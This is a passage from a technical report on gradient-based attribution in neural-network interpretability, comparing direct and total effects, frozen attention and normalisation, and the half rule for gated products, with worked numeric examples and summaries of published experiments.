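Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Marks and colleagues call a unit's effect on the metric its *indirect effect*, because they are measuring the part of an input change's effect that passes through the unit. In this report's terms, that is the unit's total effect on the metric.

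A *stop-gradient* makes the software treat a quantity as a constant in the backward pass, which gives the direct effect without holding anything fixed in the forward run. With a stop-gradient on w, the forward run still computes w = 6 and v = 26. In the backward pass from v, a gradient of 1 reaches u along the direct edge and a gradient of 4 reaches w, but no gradient passes from w to u. The direct scores are therefore 2 for u and 24 for w, which add up to v.

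| Sender | Total score into v | Direct score into v | Direct score × slope of the metric in v |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| w | 24 | 24 | 12 |
| Sum | 50 | 26 | 13 |

In a large network, researchers usually stop gradients at the outputs of the MLPs or of the transcoders that replace them. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It stops gradients at every transcoder output and holds the attention weights constant, so gradients flow only along the residual connections and through the values that attention moves between positions. One backward pass from a chosen feature then gives the direct edges to it from all earlier features and from the transcoders' errors.

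EAP doesn't need this step. It multiplies the gradient at the receiver's input by what the sender adds to that input, so no other unit lies between the two. However, the gradient includes the effects of every path from the receiver to the output. An EAP score therefore combines the sender's direct effect on the receiver with the receiver's total effect on the metric.

Whether an effect is direct depends on which units are in the graph. If we had left w out, the whole 26 would be u's direct effect on v. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that traces circuits and describes them automatically, uses tokens, MLP neurons and output logits as its units. Attention heads are not units in its graphs, so when one neuron affects a later one through a head, the effect counts as direct.

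Stopping gradients at a whole MLP also blocks paths through neurons that the researcher has dropped from the graph. Suppose we stop gradients at w but leave it out of the graph. The only remaining edge into v has a score of 2, and the other 24 is missing. Direct scores add up to the receiver's activation only when the graph includes every sender, counting constants such as biases, and the receiver is linear in what it receives.

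### Attribution flow

Direct unit-to-unit scores describe the network's wiring on one input. To find the edges that matter for the metric, we have to bring the output back in. Arora and colleagues do this by dividing the edge's score by the receiver's activation, which gives the sender's share of the receiver, and then multiplying by the receiver's own score. They call the result the *attribution flow*:

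flow = (unit-to-unit score / receiver's activation) × receiver's own score

In the example, v's score is 26 × 0.5 = 13. The direct edge from u provides 2/26 of v, so its flow is 2/26 × 13 = 1. The edge from w provides the other 24/26, so its flow is 12. The two flows add up to the whole metric and match the scores that EAP gives with a zero baseline.

This is no coincidence. The receiver's own score is its activation times the gradient of the metric with respect to it, so the activation cancels:

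flow = unit-to-unit score × gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver

The cancellation matters when the receiver's activation is close to zero. Suppose a receiver gets 10 from one sender and −9.9 from another, so its activation is 0.1, and the metric's gradient with respect to that activation is 0.5. The senders' shares are 100 and −99, but multiplying them by the receiver's score of 0.05 gives flows of 5 and −4.95, which are the right estimates for cutting each edge alone. If the activation is exactly zero, the first formula divides by zero while the second still works, so it's safer to use the second and never compute the shares.

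Computing it this way doesn't restore a receiver that an earlier step has removed. Researchers often choose the units first and score the edges afterwards. This receiver's own score is 0.05, so it would probably not be chosen, and its two large edges would be dropped with it. Adding up absolute edge scores, as *Beyond Patching* does, would rank it high. But a ReLU unit that is off passes no gradient back, so all its incoming edges score zero.

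Attribution flow also accounts for the sign of the receiver's effect on the metric. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation can be negative and still raise the metric. Suppose the receiver's activation is −4 and the metric's gradient with respect to it is −2, so the receiver's own score is 8. A sender that contributes −3 to that activation has a unit-to-unit score of −3, so it appears to oppose the output. Its flow is −3 × −2 = 6, which correctly shows that it supports the output.

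When the baseline isn't zero, the formula with the division has to divide by the change in a unit's activation rather than by the activation itself. Suppose that u is 1 on a contrasting input, which makes w = 3, v = 13 and the metric 6.5. The direct scores for the difference between the two inputs are 1 from u and 12 from w, and v's own score is 13 × 0.5 = 6.5. Dividing by v's activation of 26 gives flows of 0.25 and 3, which add up to only half of the change in the metric. Dividing by the change in v, which is 13, gives 0.5 and 6, which add up to the full 6.5.

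### Adding up paths

We can compute total effects from the direct edges without another backward pass. To get the total slope between two units, we multiply the direct slopes along each path between them and add the products. The total slope from u to v is 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, where 1 comes from the direct edge and 3 × 4 from the path through w.

*SCAN* (2026), a method for changing facts that a language model has learned, does this for all pairs of units at once. It puts the direct scores into a matrix A. The entries of A² then cover paths of two steps, those of A³ paths of three steps, and so on, and the total is

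B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In a network without loops, the series ends after the longest path. The entries have to be shares or slopes for the products to make sense. In shares, u provides all of w and w provides 24/26 of v, so the path through w carries 24/26 of v. With the direct 2/26 this makes 1, meaning that all of v goes back to u. If we multiplied the raw scores along the path instead, we would get 6 × 24 = 144, because each raw score already contains its sender's activation.

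Summing over paths also lets us prune a graph of direct edges by effect on the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps the features that account for 80 per cent of the effect on the final logit, then the edges that account for 95 per cent of what remains. Its features come from a cross-layer transcoder, so each edge score is a sum over all the layers the sender writes to.

Turning paths into a graph can easily count the same contribution twice. In the example, the edge from w to v lies on a path that begins at w and on a longer one that begins at u. Each path contributes 12 to the metric, so adding them would give the edge 24, more than the whole metric. In 2024 Dunefsky and colleagues solved this by scoring each edge using only the contributions of paths that begin with it, so this edge gets 12. If the graph contains every path and the transcoders make no errors, the scores of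 the edges into each unit then add up to the unit's score. In practice there are too many paths, so the method extends the strongest ones step by step and discards the rest.

### Direct against total effects in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues tested which kind of edge score finds better circuits. They used the subject-verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues had used on Pythia-70M. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has" as the next word. The metric was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. For each of the task's four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

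The model was Llama 3.1 8B. To keep the number of pairs manageable, they first took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores of their own, which gives up to about 500,000 possible edges per example. They then computed the attribution flow of each edge in one of three ways:

- with a replacement model, which freezes attention weights and other nonlinear parts, and with stop-gradients on the MLPs between sender and receiver, which gives direct effects;
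- with the same replacement model but no stop-gradients on those MLPs, which gives total effects;
- with integrated gradients, averaging over ten steps.

For each method, they kept the edges with the largest flows and removed a neuron once it had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. They set each removed neuron to its average activation and measured faithfulness and completeness.

Direct effects did at least as well as the other two methods on faithfulness and completeness at every circuit size, and reached a faithfulness of over 80 per cent with about 100,000 edges. Arora and colleagues describe 100,000 edges as 10 per cent of the candidates, but it is 20 per cent of the 500,000 they give as the maximum for one example.

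The small network shows why total effects can mislead when we use them to choose edges. They give the edge from u to v a flow of 13, which includes the signal that travels through w, so it ranks ahead of the edges from u to w and from w to v, which have 12 each. Suppose we can keep only two of these three edges and set whatever the third carries to zero. Ranking by total effects keeps the edge from u to v and one of the others, which breaks the path through w and leaves a metric of 1 out of 13. Ranking by direct effects keeps both edges of that path and leaves a metric of 12.

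Any difference between the first two methods' results comes from the stop-gradients, because the methods are otherwise identical. Integrated gradients also uses the original network instead of the replacement model, so its worse result could have several causes.

The experiment is weaker evidence about individual edges. The ablation replaced the activations of neurons, so when two neurons both stayed in the circuit, the signal between them still passed even if the method had removed their edge. The test therefore measured how well each edge score identifies neurons worth keeping. On the same task, ranking neurons by their own scores, without edge scores, came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons, which have fewer than 20,000 pairs between them. A more direct test would cut the discarded edges one by one and leave the neurons at both ends in place.

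### When total effects are the right question

A direct effect shows how a signal travels, but it doesn't predict what happens when we change the sender in a running network. If we set u to zero, w changes too, and v falls by 26, whereas the direct edge alone would predict a fall of 2. Anyone who plans to ablate or steer a unit therefore needs its total effect.

Total effects are also the right choice when we want to know what causes a unit to be active, however many steps away the causes are. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) looked for everything upstream that made one sparse feature in a model's attention layer more active. It reused the method of Marks and colleagues but replaced the usual output metric with the activation of that feature. It chose which of the nearly 600,000 features to keep using a gradient estimate of each one's total effect, so a cause several layers back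 could enter the circuit as easily as a nearby one.

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues use direct effects to draw the edges between neurons and total effects to describe what each neuron does. The total effects measure, along any path, how much of the neuron's activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron contributes to each output logit. The usual way to describe a neuron is to look at the token where it is most active and at the words it promotes directly. Arora and colleagues suspected that this misses influences from far back in the text and effects on much later positions.

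To find out, they took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the passages that activated each one most. Then they divided each neuron's activation among the preceding tokens, ignoring the marker at the start of the text, which receives most of the attribution in later layers. The nearest eight tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. Effects on the output reached just as far. In more than half the cases, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction.

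The tokens' contributions are total effects, but they can be added because no token vector lies upstream of another. The entries of the residual stream at one layer can be added for the same reason, and in *ADAG*'s replacement model their scores sum exactly to the output logit.

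## Stop-gradient on attention and normalisation

*ADAG* can divide a logit exactly among the entries of the stream because its replacement model treats certain quantities as constants. Two of these, found in every transformer, are the attention weights, which multiply the values, and the normalisation denominators, which divide the stream. Both depend on the input, so the gradient in the original network also includes the effect of changes in them.

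### Freezing the network on one input

A *replacement model* is a version of the network that gives the same output on one input but has some nonlinear parts frozen. To make one, we run the network on the input, record every attention weight and normalisation denominator, and treat them as constants. Attention then takes a weighted sum of values with fixed weights, and normalisation divides the stream by a fixed number. The output stays the same because the constants equal the numbers the network computes on this input, so a different input needs a new replacement model.

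In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) put a stop-gradient on the attention weights and the normalisation denominators, then multiplied activations by gradients as usual, without building a second network. This takes no longer than the ordinary method, since the backward pass has fewer steps. The MLPs remain nonlinear unless the researcher also freezes their activation functions or replaces the MLPs with transcoders.

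Freezing is meant to ensure *conservation*, which means that the scores in one layer add up to the metric, or to its change from the baseline. Linear functions have this property if any constant term counts as a unit of its own. Without conservation, a score can't be read consistently as a share of the output, though conservation doesn't prove that the shares are right.

Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the input scores with the output of two transformers. With attention and normalisation both frozen, the sums followed the outputs closely, with small differences that probably came from bias terms. With ordinary gradients, the sums no longer matched the outputs well, and in a model that classified handwritten digits the two were almost anticorrelated.

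### Why scores cancel at a normalisation

If we multiply every entry of a stream by a positive number c, its root mean square also grows by a factor of c, so RMSNorm gives the same result as before. Any metric computed from the normalised stream therefore satisfies

m(cx) = m(x)

Now differentiate both sides with respect to c and set c = 1. The right-hand side doesn't contain c, so its derivative is zero. The chain rule gives the derivative of the left-hand side:

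x₁ × ∂m/∂x₁ + x₂ × ∂m/∂x₂ + … = 0

The terms on the left are the activation-times-gradient scores of the entries, with baselines of zero. They sum to zero however large the metric is.

Take x = (3, 4), and let the metric be the first entry divided by the length of x, which is 3/5 = 0.6. (The length is the root mean square times a constant, so the same argument applies.) The slopes and scores are:

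- for the first entry, a slope of 1/5 − 3²/5³ = 0.128 and a score of 3 × 0.128 = 0.384;
- for the second entry, a slope of −(3 × 4)/5³ = −0.096 and a score of 4 × −0.096 = −0.384.

If we freeze the denominator at 5, the slopes become 0.2 and 0. The scores are then 0.6 and 0, which add up to the metric.

Whenever the metric is a weighted sum of the normalised entries, the two kinds of score are related by

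ordinary score = frozen score − m × the entry's share of the squared length

The shares here are 9/25 and 16/25, so the ordinary scores are 0.6 − 0.216 = 0.384 and 0 − 0.384 = −0.384. Since the shares add up to 1, the correction subtracts exactly m in total. The correction also distorts rankings, because the two scores are equal in absolute size even though the first entry supplies all of the 0.6 and the second supplies none.

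In practice, normalisation layers add a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is almost but not fully complete. For LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean before dividing, Ali and colleagues proved that the fraction of the total score that remains is ε / (variance + ε). With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, about one millionth of the score remains.

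This also affects the scores of whole vectors. The last normalisation applies to the sum of the token's starting vector and every block's output, so the direct scores of these parts add up to zero with ordinary gradients, but to the logit when that normalisation's denominator is frozen.

### Rescaling as self-repair

The cancellation partly reflects a real effect, which the second entry's ordinary score of −0.384 estimates. Setting that entry to zero reduces the length from 5 to 3 and raises the metric from 0.6 to 1. The entry therefore lowers the metric by lengthening the stream, but its frozen score of 0 leaves out this effect.

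The frozen score is more accurate for the first entry. Setting that entry to zero lowers the metric by 0.6, but the ordinary score predicts a drop of only 0.384. The ordinary score is too low because normalisation produces a simple form of *self-repair*. When the first entry shrinks slightly, the length shrinks too, so normalisation magnifies what is left of the entry. The ordinary score extrapolates this compensation all the way to zero, but an entry set to zero is still zero after normalisation.

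A unit usually supplies only part of an entry. Suppose one unit adds 2 to the first entry and another adds 1.

| Change to the stream (3, 4) | True fall in the metric | Ordinary estimate | Frozen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the unit that adds 1 | 0.153 | 0.128 | 0.2 |
| Remove the unit that adds 2 | 0.357 | 0.256 | 0.4 |
| Remove both | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| Set the second entry to zero | −0.4 | −0.384 | 0 |
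| Replace the 3 with −3 | 1.2 | 0.768 | 1.2 |

Removing the unit that adds 2 reduces the length to 4.12, so the remaining 1 contributes 0.24 to the metric instead of 0.2. The frozen estimate omits this increase and is too high, while the ordinary estimate overestimates the increase and is too low. The ordinary estimate is closer for the smaller unit, and the frozen estimate is closer for the larger one.

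The last row resembles activation patching, and its frozen denominator is exactly right because the new stream points in another direction but has the same length. Two prompts that differ only in a name should also produce streams of similar length. This suggests that freezing the denominators will help most when the baseline comes from a closely matched prompt.

### Which freeze helps more

Attention breaks conservation because the ordinary gradient adds a token's effect through the attention weights to its effect through its value. Ali and colleagues showed that when the attention scores and the inputs both average zero under the attention weights, the total activation-times-gradient score going into the head exceeds the total coming out by twice the covariance between the attention scores and the inputs, multiplied by the gradient at the output. This covariance is rarely zero, because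 the network computes the attention scores from the same inputs.

They tested each freeze separately on nine classification datasets, seven of them text. For text, they started with a sentence of "unknown" tokens and restored the real tokens in order of score, highest first. A good ranking makes the probability of the correct class rise early, which increases the area under the probability curve. Averaged over the nine datasets, the area was 0.728 with ordinary gradients, 0.737 with frozen attention, 0.777 with frozen denominators and 0.783 with both. Freezing only the denominators gave about nine-tenths of the improvement from freezing both. These scores were for inputs, and a method can rank words well without ranking internal units well.

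### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to internal units. Its method, *relevance patching*, keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the ordinary gradient with one that follows the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. In their tests, this meant freezing the normalisation denominators and the activation functions and, in gated models, halving the gradient at the gates. Relevance patching takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching.

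The experiment used 100 pairs of prompts for the Mary-and-John task, with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. For each model, the table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the exact effects of patching the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. The first figure is for attribution patching and the second is for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
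|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
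| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching already had a correlation of 0.98. The gains were largest for MLP outputs. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, attribution patching was no better than chance, while RelP almost reproduced the ranking from exact patching. RelP was much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62.

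Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not freeze the attention weights in any model, so these results do not support freezing attention. RelP always froze both the denominators and the activation functions, so the results also do not show how much each contributed to the gain. The gain in the residual stream fits Nanda's explanation that attribution patching fails there because the activations are large and LayerNorm makes the response nonlinear. Correlation also does not depend on scale, so estimates that were all double the true effects would still correlate perfectly with them.

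A second test compared circuits of sparse features in Pythia-70M on the subject-verb task. The circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps for each input.

### Linear edges in circuit tracing

For estimating the effect of a patch, freezing is useful only if it makes the estimate more accurate. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, uses it for another reason, which is to give the edges between features a definite meaning. Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* for each prompt in three steps:

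1. Replace the MLPs with cross-layer transcoder features.
2. At each layer and token, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoders' version, as a constant.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt.

The second step matters because the transcoders alone often change the model's prediction. After all three, the activations and logits match the original exactly.

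A signal from one feature to another now passes only through additions and multiplications by constants. The edge between them is the sender's activation times the weight of their connection, as in the transcoder graphs of Dunefsky and colleagues. On a given prompt, this weight is a sum over all the paths from the sender's decoder vectors to the receiver's encoder vector, through residual connections and the heads' value and output matrices. Suppose a feature with an activation of 3 at an earlier token reaches the receiver through one head. The head's matrices transform the feature's decoder vector, and the result has a dot product of 0.5 with the receiver's encoder vector. If the attention weight is 0.88 and the normalisations along the way divide by 2 in total, the edge is 3 × 0.5 × 0.88 / 2 = 0.66.

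The edges into a feature add up to its input, with biases counted as senders. The only nonlinearity left is the feature's threshold, below which its activation is zero. So an edge correctly predicts how a change in the sender affects the receiver's input, but it predicts the effect on the receiver's activation only while the input stays above the threshold.

A replacement model can match the original exactly on one prompt and still work differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but departs from it further away. They tested the graphs by perturbing features in the original model. The effects generally agreed with the graphs in direction, with some deviations.

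Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In their graph, strong paths lead to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has hardly any effect. They suspect that "National" mainly influenced where the model attended, which the graph can't show.

### What frozen attention hides

No gradient flows back through a frozen attention weight. A unit that affects the output only through a head's queries or keys therefore scores zero, and a unit that affects both the values and the attention weights is scored only for its effect through the values. The second case can be worse, because the partial score is easy to mistake for a complete one.

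The head from the first section attends to two tokens with attention scores of 2 and 0 and values of 1 and 5. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 1.48. Suppose a unit a = 1 at the first token supplies both that token's value, a, and its attention score, 2a. With the weights frozen, the unit's activation times gradient is 0.88, so it seems to raise the output. But if we set the unit to zero and rerun the head, both attention scores are 0, the weights become 0.5 each, and the output is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Removing the unit raises the output by 1.02 because its main effect was to keep attention away from the larger value.

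The ordinary gradient doesn't solve the problem. It gives the unit a total score of 0.04, from 0.88 for its effect through the value and −0.84 for its effect through the attention weights. This score at least includes the attention effect, but the slope at the current weights greatly understates the effect of removing the unit.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, concede that this omission makes their earlier graphs useless for many prompts. In one prompt, the first sentence is about happy visits to Aunt Sally, and the second breaks off at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The main edge in the old graph correctly runs from "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the output, but it doesn't explain why the model copied that word rather than another. Another prompt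 is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The old graph has an edge from the letter B to the answer B, but it doesn't show how the model chose B over A and C.

### Tracing queries and keys separately

Kamath and colleagues keep the frozen attention weights for drawing edges and explain the weights in a separate step. Since an attention score is a dot product, we can treat the stream at each token as a sum of features, multiply out the product and get one term for every pair of features:

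attention score = sum over pairs of (query-side activation × key-side activation × weight of the pair)

The weight of a pair of features depends on their vectors and the head's query and key matrices. If the features' activations are 2 and 3 and the weight is 0.4, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. The full sum also includes terms for biases and for the part of the input that the features don't reconstruct. The terms in this sum are called *query-key attributions*, and sorting them by size shows which combinations made the head attend to a token.

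The researcher also has to know which heads to examine, so Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of each edge passes through each head. This is impractical when two features are many layers apart, because the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance. They avoid this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. However, without transcoders the effects that pass through MLPs are nonlinear, so the method loses part of the linearity that circuit tracing gained by freezing attention and normalisation.

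For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end had high scores partly because features for names, and specifically for names of aunts and uncles, were active on that token. To test this, the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on the key side, in those heads only. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted other typical names for an aunt. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

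A question about bananas shows more clearly what the old graphs left out. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features leading to the answer received strong inputs from fairly similar features on the word "banana", but through different heads. In one set of heads, pairing yellow with banana raised the attention score and pairing red with banana lowered it. Another set had the opposite effects. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with only frozen edges would show "banana" as a cause in both cases but leave out the comparison with the colour.

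Query-key attributions explain a token's attention score before the softmax, but they don't fully explain its attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues have to look for important negative effects at other tokens by hand. They also leave positional information for later work, although a head that copies a name probably needs information about which mention was the most recent. The attributions for a score don't add up to the metric, so we can't directly compare a pair's attribution of 2.4 with the frozen scores of features in the graph.

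### Passing scores through the softmax

The alternative is to let gradients flow through the attention weights, so that the queries and keys get a share of the credit for the output. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) does this but still treats the normalisation denominators as constants. It splits the credit for each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two factors, then passes the weight's half back through the softmax by activation times gradient.

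AttnLRP deliberately gives up some conservation. When all the attention scores are zero, the softmax still gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N, so the attention scores don't account for that part of the weight. AttnLRP assigns it to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues argue that assigning it to the attention scores instead makes the method unstable. On one example, the two earlier rules that did so produced relevance scores as large as 10¹⁵.

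Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the frozen-attention method by replacing tokens in order of importance. On next-word prediction with LLaMa 2-7b, the gap between the results of replacing the least important tokens first and the most important first was 10.93 for AttnLRP and 7.85 for frozen attention (larger is better). They also tested how often the top-scoring token in a passage was part of the correct answer to a question. On Mixtral 8x7b, this was 96 per cent for AttnLRP and 50 per cent for frozen attention, and on Flan-T5-XL it was 94 and 91 per cent. They link the larger difference on Mixtral to its expert layers and gated MLPs. The two methods also treat these components differently, so the small difference on Flan-T5-XL is better evidence about attention than the large one on Mixtral.

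Later comparisons don't settle which choice is better. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both methods with the true effects of masking one token at a time in BERT, fine-tuned to classify text. On short film-review sentences, the correlation with the true effects was 0.52 for frozen attention and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing helped most in the middle and late layers. The paper suggests that when several attention scores are large but similar, the slope of the softmax poorly predicts the effect of removing one token, as in the example where the slope gave 0.04 and the true effect was −1.02. In a test that removed tokens cumulatively from the short sentences, AttnLRP did slightly better.

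In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which the model has to choose the right verb form. They counted how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | Ordinary gradient | Frozen attention | AttnLRP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 21% | 56% | 64% | 8% |
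| GPT-2 XL | 32% | 82% | 78% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 75% | 89% | 24% |

Activation times the ordinary gradient was barely better than chance on GPT-2 XL, while both methods with frozen denominators found the subject in most sentences. That supports freezing the denominators, but whether to freeze attention as well seems to depend on the model, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. The test assumes that a model which picks the right verb must rely on the subject, although other words in the sentence can reveal whether the subject is singular or plural.

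*Revisiting LRP* points out that these methods give no credit to the encoding of token positions, which also breaks conservation.

### What question a frozen score answers

With attention and denominators frozen, the scores divide up the output given the attention pattern and rescaling the network used. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes frozen attention in this way, as explaining the network conditional on its actual attention pattern. In the terms of the first section, a score estimates how much of the output is *owed* to a unit. It suits questions such as which tokens supplied the content of an answer, or which features make up a receiver's input. In the (3, 4) example, 0 is the right score for how much of the output is owed to the second entry, even though removing that entry would change the metric by 0.4.

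Whether a unit is *necessary* depends on what happens when it is removed from the original network, where attention and the normalisation denominators change in response. Freezing a denominator leaves out a rescaling of the whole residual stream, which is often small when the two prompts are closely matched. Freezing attention can leave out the unit's main effect, and this omission can't be detected from the score.

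We can measure a unit's effect through the attention weights by removing the unit twice, once with the weights held at their original values and once with the weights free to change. In the two-token example, the first ablation lowers the output by 0.88 and the second raises it by 1.02. The change in attention therefore raises the output by 1.90, which is more than twice the size of the effect given by the frozen score.

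## Gates: double counting, thresholds and learned masks

An attention weight is one example of a *gate*, a factor that multiplies a signal and controls how much of it passes. Transformers contain other gates, and gradients are misleading about them in different ways. When the same unit feeds both the gate and the signal, the gradient counts the unit twice. When a gate switches abruptly between open and shut, the gradient doesn't show how close the gate is to switching. Because of such errors, some researchers have stopped using gradients to identify which units matter and train a second network to do it instead.

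### Products of two signals

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of double counting. A unit X = 3 feeds two factors through weights of 4 and 5, so the factors are 12 and 15 and their product is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180. By the product rule, the slope of the product with respect to X is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so the score is 3 × 120 = 360, twice the actual drop.

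Each term of the slope treats one factor as fixed. The first term gives 3 × 60 = 180 for the effect of X through the first factor, and the second gives another 180 for its effect through the second. Each is correct on its own, because the product is zero if either factor is zero, as in the AND network.

The doubling doesn't depend on these weights. For a normalised stream, we saw that m(cx) = m(x), which makes the scores sum to zero. If the metric is instead a product of two factors that both grow in proportion to the stream, then m(cx) = c² × m(x). Differentiating with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

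x₁ × ∂m/∂x₁ + x₂ × ∂m/∂x₂ + … = 2m

Arora and colleagues use this result to justify the *half rule*, which divides the gradient by 2 wherever the backward pass crosses a product of two signals. In the example, the slope becomes 60 and the score 180. The rule affects rankings as well as totals, because without it every gated MLP along a path doubles the path's score. A path through three of them gets eight times the correct score, while a path along the residual connections is scored correctly.

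Edin and colleagues halve the gradient in three places: where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and where the two signals in a gated MLP multiply each other. Arora and colleagues need to halve it only in the MLPs, because they freeze the attention weights. Freezing one factor also restores conservation. If we hold the second factor at 15, the score of X is 3 × 4 × 15 = 180. However, freezing gives all the credit to the units that feed the unfrozen factor, while halving splits the credit equally between the two factors. Achtibat and colleagues defend the equal split as a *Shapley value*, which is the average amount a factor adds across every order in which we could switch the factors on. The first factor we switch on adds nothing and the second adds 180, so each averages 90.

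### When halving undercounts

The half rule gives the right answer for X because X supplies everything in both factors. Suppose instead that a unit supplies a share p of the first factor and a share r of the second. Removing it leaves (1 − p)(1 − r) of the product, so the product falls by a fraction p + r − pr. The ordinary score predicts p + r, and the half rule predicts (p + r)/2. With a product of 180, this gives:

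| Share of first factor | Share of second factor | True fall | Ordinary score | Halved score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 180 | 360 | 180 |
| All | None | 180 | 180 | 90 |
| Half | Half | 135 | 180 | 90 |
| A tenth | A tenth | 34.2 | 36 | 18 |

Edin and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the second row. They write that a head's output may contribute much more to one factor than to the other, which makes dividing by 2 too coarse a correction.

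The last row shows that halving can fail even when a unit feeds both factors equally. Removing a small unit hardly changes either factor, so there is hardly any double counting to correct, and the halved score predicts only about half the effect of removing the unit. Most units in a large transformer are probably small in this sense, because each supplies only a little of the stream. The halved scores of all the units still add up to 180, so they remain reasonable as shares of the product.

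The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. If X changes from 3 to 2.9 instead of to zero, the product falls by 11.8, while the ordinary score is 12 and the halved score is 6. Attribution patching between two closely matched prompts involves many such small changes, so the half rule should make its estimates worse. Relevance patching still beat ordinary gradients in gated models, but it combines halving with freezing, so we can't tell whether halving helped or hurt.

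Edin and colleagues tested the half rule by removing it from their full method and scoring input tokens again. They used five language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and six datasets of questions, factual claims and other short texts. They measured how far the output fell when they removed the highest-scoring tokens, and how far it fell when they kept only those tokens. Both measures were worse without the rule in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the first measure dropped from 0.59 to 0.09.

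That is strong evidence for the half rule when the units are tokens. A token's embedding is the whole stream at its position at the start of the network, so it resembles X in the first row of the table. Edin and colleagues expect the result to carry over to circuits, because the same gradients produce both kinds of score. The table gives a reason to doubt this, since a head or a neuron supplies only part of the stream. The results for circuits are also less clear. On the MIB benchmark with Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues scored edges between heads and MLPs with the half rule and frozen nonlinear parts. Their circuits were on average 0.08 away from perfect faithfulness, the same as with ordinary edge attribution patching.

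### Gates set from outside the stream

Some gates don't cause double counting because the units we are scoring don't feed them. The diffusion transformers that *DifFRACT* studies multiply every entry of an MLP's output by a gate before adding it to the stream. The network computes these gates from the current denoising step and a summary of the prompt. For one prompt and one step they are constants, with the same values at every position in the image, so they enter the edge score as a fixed factor:

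edge score = sender's activation × sum over entries of (gradient × gate × sender's decoder vector)

Suppose the sender's activation is 3, its decoder vector is (1, 1), the gradient is (2, 1) and the gate is (0.5, 0). The score is 3 × (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) = 3. Without the gate it would be 9, most of it for signal that the gate removes. The score should not be halved, because only one factor depends on the sender.

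Treating these gates as constants has the same drawback as freezing attention. The prompt influences the image partly by setting the gates, and the graph can't show that influence. Graphs from two denoising steps are also harder to compare, since an edge may shrink because the gate closed rather than because the sender became less active.

### Activation functions as gates

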